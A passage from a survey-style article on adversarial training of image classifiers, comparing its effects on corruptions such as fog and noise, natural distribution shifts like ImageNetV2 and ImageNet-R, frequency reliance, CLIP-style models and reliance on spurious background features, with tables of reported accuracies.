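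Ford and colleagues also found that a network adversarially trained on MNIST resisted small attacks on clean images but did worse than a standard network in noise. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can resist small l-infinity perturbations by rounding each pixel to black or white, which has little to do with recognising digits. In Gaussian noise with s = 0.3, the adversarially trained network scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for the standard network. In pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, it scored 27.5% against 81.4%.

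The link between noise and attacks is still useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks follow. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have raised doubts about them.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

Noise is one of many image corruptions. Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, to compare a standard network with the public CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The accuracies below are averages over five severity levels.

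| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
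| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 76.3% to 80.9%, but it helped with only eight of the fifteen corruptions. Some of the losses arise because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by about nine points, but this cannot explain the results for fog and contrast. At the mildest contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was eight points behind the normally trained one, and at the most severe it was thirty points behind (55.3% against 85.7%).

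The result also depends on the comparison network and on the score. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained another standard network, which reached only 82.3% on contrast. Compared with that network, the adversarially trained network's loss on contrast shrinks to about five points, while its loss on fog stays at about seventeen. They also calculated the mean corruption error, using their standard network as the baseline of 100. The adversarially trained network scored 108, which is worse, even though its average accuracy was higher. The score is built from ratios of error rates, so it gives a lot of weight to fog, where the network's error rate was 2.7 times the baseline's.

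Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images more when the perturbation budget is small. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained the same kind of network with different budgets. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with an l-infinity budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. Under the l2 norm, it peaked at 83.4% with a budget of 0.1 and fell to 73.7% with a budget of 1. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports that networks trained with smaller budgets did better on corruptions. The network most robust to attacks is therefore usually not the most robust to corruptions.

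No budget improved accuracy on fog or contrast. Even at an l2 budget of 0.01, accuracy on contrast fell from 76.4% to 72.3%, and at a budget of 1 it was 44.0%. The overall gain also nearly disappeared on larger images, with the best l2 budget raising accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on images with one strength of random noise did best near that strength, and worse on both cleaner and noisier images. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the attack may use any perturbation up to the budget. Ford and colleagues report on an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise. It correctly classified 57% of images with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the noisy images were also JPEG-compressed, although people can hardly see the difference.

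A network can also classify corrupted images reasonably well and still have almost no resistance to attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, whose representations passed through progressively narrower bottlenecks. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images, while adversarial robustness was low at every width. Because adversarial robustness had little room to fall, the experiment is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness have separate causes.

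### A frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues asked how fog and contrast changes differ from noise. Any image is a sum of wave patterns that look like light and dark stripes of various widths and directions. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, represent gradual changes, such as the shift from a bright sky to dark ground, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, represent grain and fine edges. Noise adds patterns at all frequencies and blur mostly removes high ones, but fog and lower contrast mainly change the low frequencies, where natural images have most of their content.

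Yin and colleagues made a Fourier sensitivity map to see which patterns disturb a network. They added one wave pattern at a time, with an l2 norm of 4, to 1,000 test images and recorded the network's error rate. Each point on the map represents one pattern, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. The standard network made many errors everywhere except near the centre. Adversarial training and training on noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies, but slightly enlarged the high-error area near the centre. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

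These maps fit the idea that both kinds of training make a network rely less on high frequencies, but a direct intervention is better evidence. Yin and colleagues trained a network without any attacks, behind a filter that removes high frequencies from every image. Its accuracy was higher than the standard network's on Gaussian blur (89.3% versus 72.7%) and shot noise (74.5% versus 67.7%), but lower on fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and contrast (69.2% versus 82.3%). The filter thus reproduced much of the uneven effect of adversarial training.

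Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) found a similar trade-off with a different method. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, they penalised abrupt variation in the output of a network's first layer. This improved performance on all the high-frequency corruptions but reduced it on fog, contrast and brightness. They avoided the trade-off by averaging the predictions of two networks, one specialised in high frequencies and the other in low frequencies.

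The frequency explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, which should have protected it against fog if only frequency mattered. Instead, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but cannot ignore low ones without losing most of the image.

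Data augmentation can also improve robustness to corruptions without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, after removing the transformations that directly change brightness and contrast. The network reached 94.6% accuracy on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 86.1% on average over all the corruptions. Good results on this benchmark therefore need not come from adversarial robustness.

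### Low frequencies are not shapes

Frequency describes the scale of a pattern, not what the pattern belongs to. In a photograph of a cow, the low frequencies include the cow's rough outline as well as the green of the meadow, and the high frequencies include the texture of its coat as well as the sharp edges that define its shape. These results therefore don't by themselves show a move from texture to shape, and so towards the intended features.

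Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep the low frequencies, which left only blobs of colour. These networks still classified more than 30% of test pictures correctly. Networks trained on only the high frequencies, which are almost invisible to people, exceeded 50%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain patterns that predict the label without showing a recognisable object. A network that stops using the high-frequency patterns may simply rely more on colour and background.

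People rely on a narrow band of middle frequencies to recognize objects, rather than on low frequencies in general. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks to name objects in pictures with noise in one frequency band at a time. Noise disrupted people's recognition only within a band about one octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest), at roughly 28 to 56 stripes across the picture. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, and the widest belonged to an adversarially trained network. Among ten versions of one network, more adversarial training was associated with a wider band, further from the human one.

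Some of the extra sensitivity in that comparison may come from low contrast rather than from the noise. The test images had a fifth of their normal contrast, and adversarially trained networks do badly when contrast is low.

### Do low frequencies explain resistance to attacks?

Reliance on low frequencies explains much of the uneven performance on corruptions, but that doesn't establish that it also explains why a network resists attacks. Yin and colleagues found that successful perturbations of a standard network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, while those of an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that standard models are harmed mostly by an attack's middle and high frequencies, and adversarially trained models mostly by its low and middle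 frequencies.

Removing high frequencies would not make a standard network safe, because its sensitivity map shows weaknesses at nearly every frequency. An attacker could use lower ones, which is why Yin and colleagues expected defences based on JPEG compression to fail. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks on models that answer questions about pictures succeeded about as often with only low frequencies (79%) as with only high ones (82%). Reliance on high frequencies also varies between datasets. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard model trained on ImageNet relies on them less than one trained on CIFAR-10.

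Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the causal claim with neurally guided networks, which are trained both to classify images and to make their internal representations resemble activity recorded in a region of the human visual cortex. Guidance from later stages of visual processing makes the networks harder to attack. Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured how the successful perturbations were spread across spatial frequencies, assuming that an attack concentrates on the frequencies the network relies on most.

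The correlations appeared to strongly support a frequency explanation. Networks that relied more on the lowest frequencies were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.98 for the middle band that people use.

Shao and colleagues then tried to make networks more robust by changing the frequencies in the training images directly. In 30% or 50% of the images, they scrambled the positions of the wave patterns outside a chosen band, so that only that band still showed the object. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but favouring the human band made them easier to attack, and a stronger bias made this worse. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness little or not at all, although it changed which frequencies the networks relied on far more than neural guidance had. Favouring both bands made the networks less robust than the baseline.

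The shift in frequencies is probably mostly a by-product of whatever makes neurally guided networks robust. The experiment used only one small architecture and 50 classes, and changed only the training images. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network did improve robustness, though such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks follow. They also did not study adversarially trained networks, in which low frequencies could matter more. But the correlation was 0.98, and imposing the same bias still did harm, which is a good reason to distrust explanations based on correlations alone. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper that contradicts several other accounts of robustness based on a network's biases.

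### Transfer between types of attack

Robustness to one type of attack can also reduce robustness to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, each at a range of strengths, and tested them against 32 attacks. Three types used the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. A fourth changed the values that JPEG compression works with, and the fifth, the elastic attack, smoothly warped the image.

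Training against strong elastic attacks generally improved accuracy against those attacks and lowered it against all other types. Robustness transferred better between norms. Compared with l-infinity training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against every other type, including elastic attacks. Kang and colleagues warn that testing at a single budget can mislead, since an attack may look stronger only because its budget is larger, so they drew only conclusions that held across a range of budgets.

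One response is to train against several threat models together. *RAMP* (2024) does this with attacks in several norms, and reports better robustness to corruptions and to attacks not used in training. This widens the set of changes that a network can withstand, but the developer still has to choose which attacks to train on. A person can recognize the same object in a warped or foggy picture, even though the picture may be far from the original in all the usual norms.

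## Two hundred ImageNet models under natural distribution shift

Noise, simulated fog, warping and adversarial perturbations are changes that software makes to an existing picture. A classifier in use is more often given a new picture, taken by someone else with a different camera. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new pictures. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, a collection about a hundred times larger than those in earlier work.

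### The models and the tests

The collection includes 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. Others used adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. Another group was trained on much more data, in some cases a billion Instagram pictures.

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images. Their synthetic tests include 38 corruptions and four projected gradient descent attacks, with l-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. A natural shift uses unaltered photographs whose labels people have checked, so an ideal classifier should do about as well on them as on the original test. For one natural test, ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues collected a second ImageNet test set in 2019 by repeating the original procedure. Other natural tests use photographs of objects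 in varied scenes (ObjectNet) or frames from videos.

ImageNet-A is a special case because it contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A model's score on ImageNet-A therefore depends partly on how much it resembles the ResNet-50 used to filter the pictures.

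### Separating robustness from accuracy

Models that do better on the ordinary test usually do better on shifted tests too. Among the standard models, accuracy on the ordinary test predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). Any change that improves a network in general will therefore raise its score on shifted pictures, and a researcher who looks only at that score may mistake general improvement for robustness.

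This may have happened in a study by Gu and colleagues, who found a correlation near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes, such as brightness and saturation, and stability across video frames. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.5.

They make this correction with effective robustness, the shifted accuracy beyond what the trend through the standard models predicts. If acc₁ and acc₂ are accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests, and β is the trend, the effective robustness of a model f is

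ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

To find β, they convert both accuracies to logits and fit a straight line. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A gain of one percentage point changes the logit more near 100% accuracy than near 50%.

Relative robustness compares a model f′ that has had some intervention with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

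Suppose that, on some shifted test, the trend halves the odds of a correct answer. A standard network f has an ordinary accuracy of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The trend predicts odds of 1.5 to 1 on the shifted test, which is 60%. f scores 60%, so its effective robustness ρ(f) is 0. An adversarially trained version, f′, scores 60% on the ordinary test and 50% on the shifted one. For an ordinary accuracy of 60%, the trend predicts odds of 0.75 to 1, or about 43%. The effective robustness of f′ is therefore about 50 − 43 = +7 points. Its relative robustness compares it with f's 60% on the shifted test, which gives 50 − 60 = −10 points. f′ loses less accuracy than the trend predicts, but f still classifies the shifted pictures more accurately. A useful intervention needs to make both numbers positive.

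### Little transfer to new photographs

Across the models with some intervention or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to norm-bounded attacks. A few of the models illustrate how this happens. DeepAugment and AugMix, in the second row, augment the training data by distorting the pictures in many ways.

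| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Average accuracy under attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 47.9% | 23.9% | 47.0% | +1.35 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 30.6% | +2.09 |

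The attacks lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than one point and the standard network's by 55 points. On ImageNetV2, the two networks' effective robustness differs by only about two points.

All the numbers in the last column are small. ImageNetV2 is so similar to the original test that models differ little after accounting for ordinary accuracy, and a correlation near zero is weaker evidence when there is so little variation to explain. But the other tests do not show general transfer either. Robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.26 with effective robustness on ObjectNet and no correlation on ImageNet-A. On single video frames, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.36 for attacks and 0.61 and 0.52 for corruptions, so some robustness may carry over there.

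### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarially trained models did much better on a test of consistency. The test uses a central video frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people judged to be similar, and a model fails if it misclassifies any of them. Ordinary accuracy here is accuracy on the central frame alone. Like adversarial robustness, the test measures worst-case performance, but the changes come from movement in the scene or the camera and are not bounded by a norm.

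On two datasets that test small natural changes, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, the adversarially trained models averaged 6.7% and 4.9% effective robustness. Across all the non-standard models, robustness to attacks correlated with effective robustness on these datasets at 0.84 and 0.70. Resistance to artificial perturbations does carry over to small natural changes, at least in this sense.

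The average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models, however, was −8.5% on the first dataset and −0.7% on the second. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that a plain ResNet-50 was usually still more accurate, even on the worst frame. Among the models trained on extra data, only EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (2.4% and 7.4%). It had trained on 300 million additional images, partly using labels that a network had produced.

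### Larger and more varied training data

Extra training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1%, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5%. These gains are small for so much data. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images gained nothing, with an effective robustness of −0.23%.

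Taori and colleagues then trained networks on random portions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. More images of the same kind therefore do not seem to raise it, at least up to the size of ImageNet. The variety of the images or the quality of their labels may matter more, though the experiments did not test either directly.

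### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation across a particular collection of models doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one of them more robust. Among the synthetic tests, robustness to brightness changes was one of the best predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56. But training a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered brightness raised its effective robustness only from −0.36 to −0.28. Another network, trained on changes of colour saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy on such pictures, compared with 12% for a baseline. But it lost 18% across neighbouring video frames, nearly as much as the baseline's 19%.

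A single group of models can also produce a correlation. Robustness to fog correlated at about −0.6 with effective robustness on neighbouring frames. Resistance to fog seems unlikely to make a classifier unstable. Adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the pattern, because they do badly in fog and well on neighbouring frames.

A weak average correlation may hide a strong one between two particular tests. Taori and colleagues say that specific synthetic shifts might still predict specific natural ones. They claim that an average over many synthetic tests does not measure robustness in general.

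The correlation also depends on which models are compared. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 small architectures on CIFAR-10, all adversarially trained, and found fairly high correlations between accuracy under attack and accuracy on every severe corruption except contrast. Because all the networks were trained the same way, these correlations may only reflect that better architectures do better on most tests. Croce and colleagues also found a clear positive correlation between accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and accuracy under attack on shifted versions of it. This shows that resistance to attacks survives a change of data, but not that it helps a network classify the new data when nobody is attacking.

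### Drawings, shopfronts and blurred photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these findings. They collected four new datasets to test whether training on artificially altered images could make models more robust to real shifts. One of them, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

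A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of these renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error on renditions to 53.2% and hardly changed the error on ordinary pictures (8.0%). DeepAugment, which the paper introduced, passes each training picture through an image-processing network whose internal values have been altered. This often distorts textures, which may make a classifier depend on them less.

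Adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 narrowed the gap between the two error rates from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the error rose more on ordinary pictures (to 25.1%) than on renditions (to 68.6%). Ranking the networks by the gap would make this one the most robust in the experiment, although it made more mistakes than the standard network on both sets.

At least one adversarially trained model did better on renditions. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests and included a model trained with projected gradient descent and layers that remove noise from its internal features. Its effective robustness was 22.7% and its relative robustness was 5.7%. Because both numbers are positive, this is better evidence than the video results that adversarial training transfers, though the noise-removing layers may account for some of the improvement.

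Hendrycks and colleagues found that every method that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurred photographs. But the methods helped little when the location changed. Networks trained to classify North American shopfronts had error rates of about 27% to 31% on similar pictures and 55% to 59% on French ones, whichever augmentation they used. On a fourth dataset, which varied the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothing, no method helped much beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

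The two groups agree on more than their dispute suggests. Taori and colleagues confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix gives a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2% on ImageNet-R, but found that DeepAugment gives none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training on distorted images prepares a network for unusual textures and blur, but there is little reason to expect it to help with other kinds of change, such as French architecture.

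### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and most learned only from ImageNet. More recently, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 models. Across all of them, it found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and either corruption robustness or out-of-domain robustness (measured on renditions, sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures). But both correlations were negative among convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet, and positive among transformers.

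They also matched 11 adversarially trained models with standard counterparts. To limit the influence of ordinary accuracy, they divided each robustness score by it. Adversarial training raised the average out-of-domain score from 0.60 to 0.63, which was not a statistically significant difference, and lowered the average corruption score from 0.66 to 0.62. Average ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying the average out-of-domain scores by average ordinary accuracy gives a rough out-of-domain accuracy of 47% with adversarial training and 49% without it. As in 2020, the adversarially trained models kept a larger share of their accuracy out of domain, but their ordinary accuracy was lower.

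Image-text models are the biggest change since 2020. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million pictures with their captions. It can classify a picture without training on ImageNet, by checking which description, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 such models with standard versions of the same networks. The image-text models had an out-of-domain score of 1.00, compared with 0.56 for the standard versions, so they did about as well on sketches and renditions as on ordinary pictures. Their corruption score was nearly the same (0.60, compared with 0.62), and their adversarial score was lower (0.10, compared with 0.18). Large gains under natural shift can therefore occur without any gain in adversarial robustness.

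Part of the explanation is that models trained on web data have already seen sketches and renditions. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites work by Fang and colleagues that traces CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a similar concern about ImageNet-C, whose corruptions may now be familiar to such models. But the image-text models also did better on out-of-domain pictures than other models trained on similarly large datasets, so Hesse and colleagues suspect that language also contributes.

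Hesse and colleagues' adversarial scores need some caution. In their tests, a standard CLIP model kept 32% of its accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Double Visual Defense* that a closely related CLIP model had no accuracy left at half that budget. Hesse and colleagues reached very similar conclusions with the stronger AutoAttack, but some of the differences among their standard models may still reflect how well a weak attack works on each network.

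Wang and colleagues also compared ways of making CLIP robust. TeCoA and FARE briefly fine-tune a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues trained their own model, ΔCLIP, on web images and used adversarial training throughout.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet under attack at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
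| Standard CLIP | 75.5% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 59.6% | 0% (higher-resolution version) |
| TeCoA, budget 4/255 | 74.9% | 64.1% | 19.8% | 74.4% | 54.2% | 42.5% |
| FARE, budget 4/255 | 70.8% | 62.2% | 23.7% | 80.2% | 56.7% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 91.3% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The TeCoA model has almost the same ordinary accuracy as standard CLIP, so this cannot explain why it does worse on every natural shift in the table. It loses 51 points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training may not be the only cause, since the fine-tuning also replaced varied web data with ImageNet. With a smaller budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy to 80.1% but still reduced ImageNet-A accuracy to 32.5%, as expected if the model had specialised in ImageNet.

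ΔCLIP supports this reading. It is far more resistant to attacks than the two fine-tuned models and does better on all four natural shifts. On ImageNet-A it almost equals OpenCLIP, a non-robust model trained on other web data, which scored 46.5%. Adversarial training therefore need not destroy the robustness that comes from varied data. The comparison cannot show that adversarial training adds to that robustness, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network with different training data and captions, and the table has no version of ΔCLIP without adversarial training.

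The fine-tuned models also failed on changes that no norm describes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 image-text models on tests that included photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models averaged 31.6% on these pictures and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, both below standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer image-text model without this fine-tuning, did best in nearly every test. A label stuck to an object changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, so there is little reason to expect training against small changes spread over the whole picture to protect against it.

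The benefit of more data also persists, with similar limits. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were corruptions, renditions, inserted objects and geometric masks laid over the picture, with no limit on size, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Their success rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Model size may explain part of this difference, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and slightly outperformed SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data.

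Larger models tend to be more robust too, but *CNS-Bench* (2025) attributes part of that advantage to their higher ordinary accuracy, the same confounder that Taori and colleagues identified. Even so, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to simple edits such as JPEG compression and altered brightness.

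Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered by their geometric masks. The networks could then handle masks of other shapes, but not masks in new colours.

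## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

A network's accuracy on new photographs does not show whether it recognised the object or the background. Many researchers expected adversarial training to make networks rely more on the object. According to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), adversarial training teaches a network to resist interference from spurious features, which should help it handle unfamiliar backgrounds as well as attacks.

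An experiment from the same year pointed the other way. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, assembled RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with the outline of each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy in each case. If a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object (the foreground) and a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a network's relative foreground sensitivity is

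RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. A network that scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects has an RFS of 0.33. A lower score means that the network depends more on the background.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, far below standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background was plain grey. Every network in the study exceeded 90% accuracy on the unaltered pictures, so poor overall accuracy does not explain these results.

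### How extra features weaken an attack

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explained the result with a linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. A number Y depends on some intended features, which they call core features, plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the intended ones but add no information about Y once the intended features are known. All the features and the noise are Gaussian. The model predicts Y as a weighted sum of all the features, and θ is the list of weights.

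An attacker may change the features by any δ whose l_p norm is at most ε. The most this can move the prediction is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm of the weights, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l2 attack the dual norm is also l2. For an l-infinity attack it is l1, the sum of the absolute weights, and for an l1 attack it is l-infinity, the largest single weight. The attacker always pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the squared error on one example becomes (|error| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Averaging over the Gaussian data gives the adversarial loss:

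L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Here σ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack. Ordinary training minimises only σ², and in this setting it finds the true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature. Adversarial training must also keep the dual norm small, and putting weight on spurious features can help do this.

Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only the intended features, the attacker can use the whole budget to perturb them. The spurious features are less predictive but undisturbed, so the model does better by giving them some weight. If the model relied only on the spurious features, the attacker would perturb those instead and leave the intended features undisturbed. At equilibrium the model uses both, and the attacker has to split its budget between them.

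### An example with two features

Suppose an intended feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated in the training data. The target Y equals the intended feature plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. A model that puts all its weight on the intended feature and one that splits its weight equally between the two features make the same predictions without an attack, with a mean squared error of 0.01, but their losses differ under attack.

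| Weight on intended feature | Weight on spurious feature | Loss under l1 attack | Loss under l2 attack | Loss under l-infinity attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

An l2 attacker can move the first model's prediction by 0.5 by changing the intended feature by 0.5. The best attack on the second model changes each feature by about 0.35, which moves the prediction by only 0.35. Shrinking both weights a little would lower the loss slightly further, but an equal split would still be best.

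An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full 0.5 at once, so the prediction moves by 0.5 however the model splits its weight between them. The split matters if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If that feature is always three times the intended one, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions, but the attacker, still limited to a change of 0.5, can move them by only 0.17. The loss falls from 0.34 to 0.06.

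The spurious feature is most useful when it is perfectly correlated with the intended feature. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal scales, moving 30% of the weight to the spurious feature raises the ordinary error from 0.01 to 0.028. It still lowers the loss under l2 attack to 0.27, but it raises the loss under l-infinity attack to 0.41. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore discourages reliance on a spurious feature that is imperfectly correlated with the intended feature and no larger in scale.

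If the spurious feature becomes independent of the intended one in new data, the mean squared error of the model with the equal split rises from 0.01 to 0.51 without any attack. The other model's error stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern by computing the best weights for a model with two intended and three spurious features. As the perturbation budget grew, l1 and l2 training put more weight on the spurious features. Under l-infinity training, this happened only after they increased the scale of those features. When they disrupted the spurious correlations, performance fell more for models that could use every feature than for models restricted to the intended ones.

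The formula for the loss is proved, but the steady growth in reliance is shown only by these numerical solutions. The theorem also assumes that intended and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for a bird and the lake behind it but not for an object's shape and colour.

The effect of the norm does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) derived the same loss, (|error| + ε‖θ‖_q)², for each example in a finite training set. On records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables per patient, training with l-infinity attacks behaved almost exactly like lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero. Training with l2 attacks resembled ridge regression, which shrinks weights but tends to keep them spread over correlated variables.

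Large networks may have a similar tendency. Earlier work found that l-infinity adversarial training makes networks depend heavily on a few important pixels, so noise or a patch over those pixels causes errors. In *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) reduced these errors by training the network to depend on pixels more evenly while keeping its resistance to attacks.

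### Objects pasted onto other backgrounds

To test whether the linear model describes real classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues used twenty of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks released by Salman and colleagues, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each architecture, five networks were trained with l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

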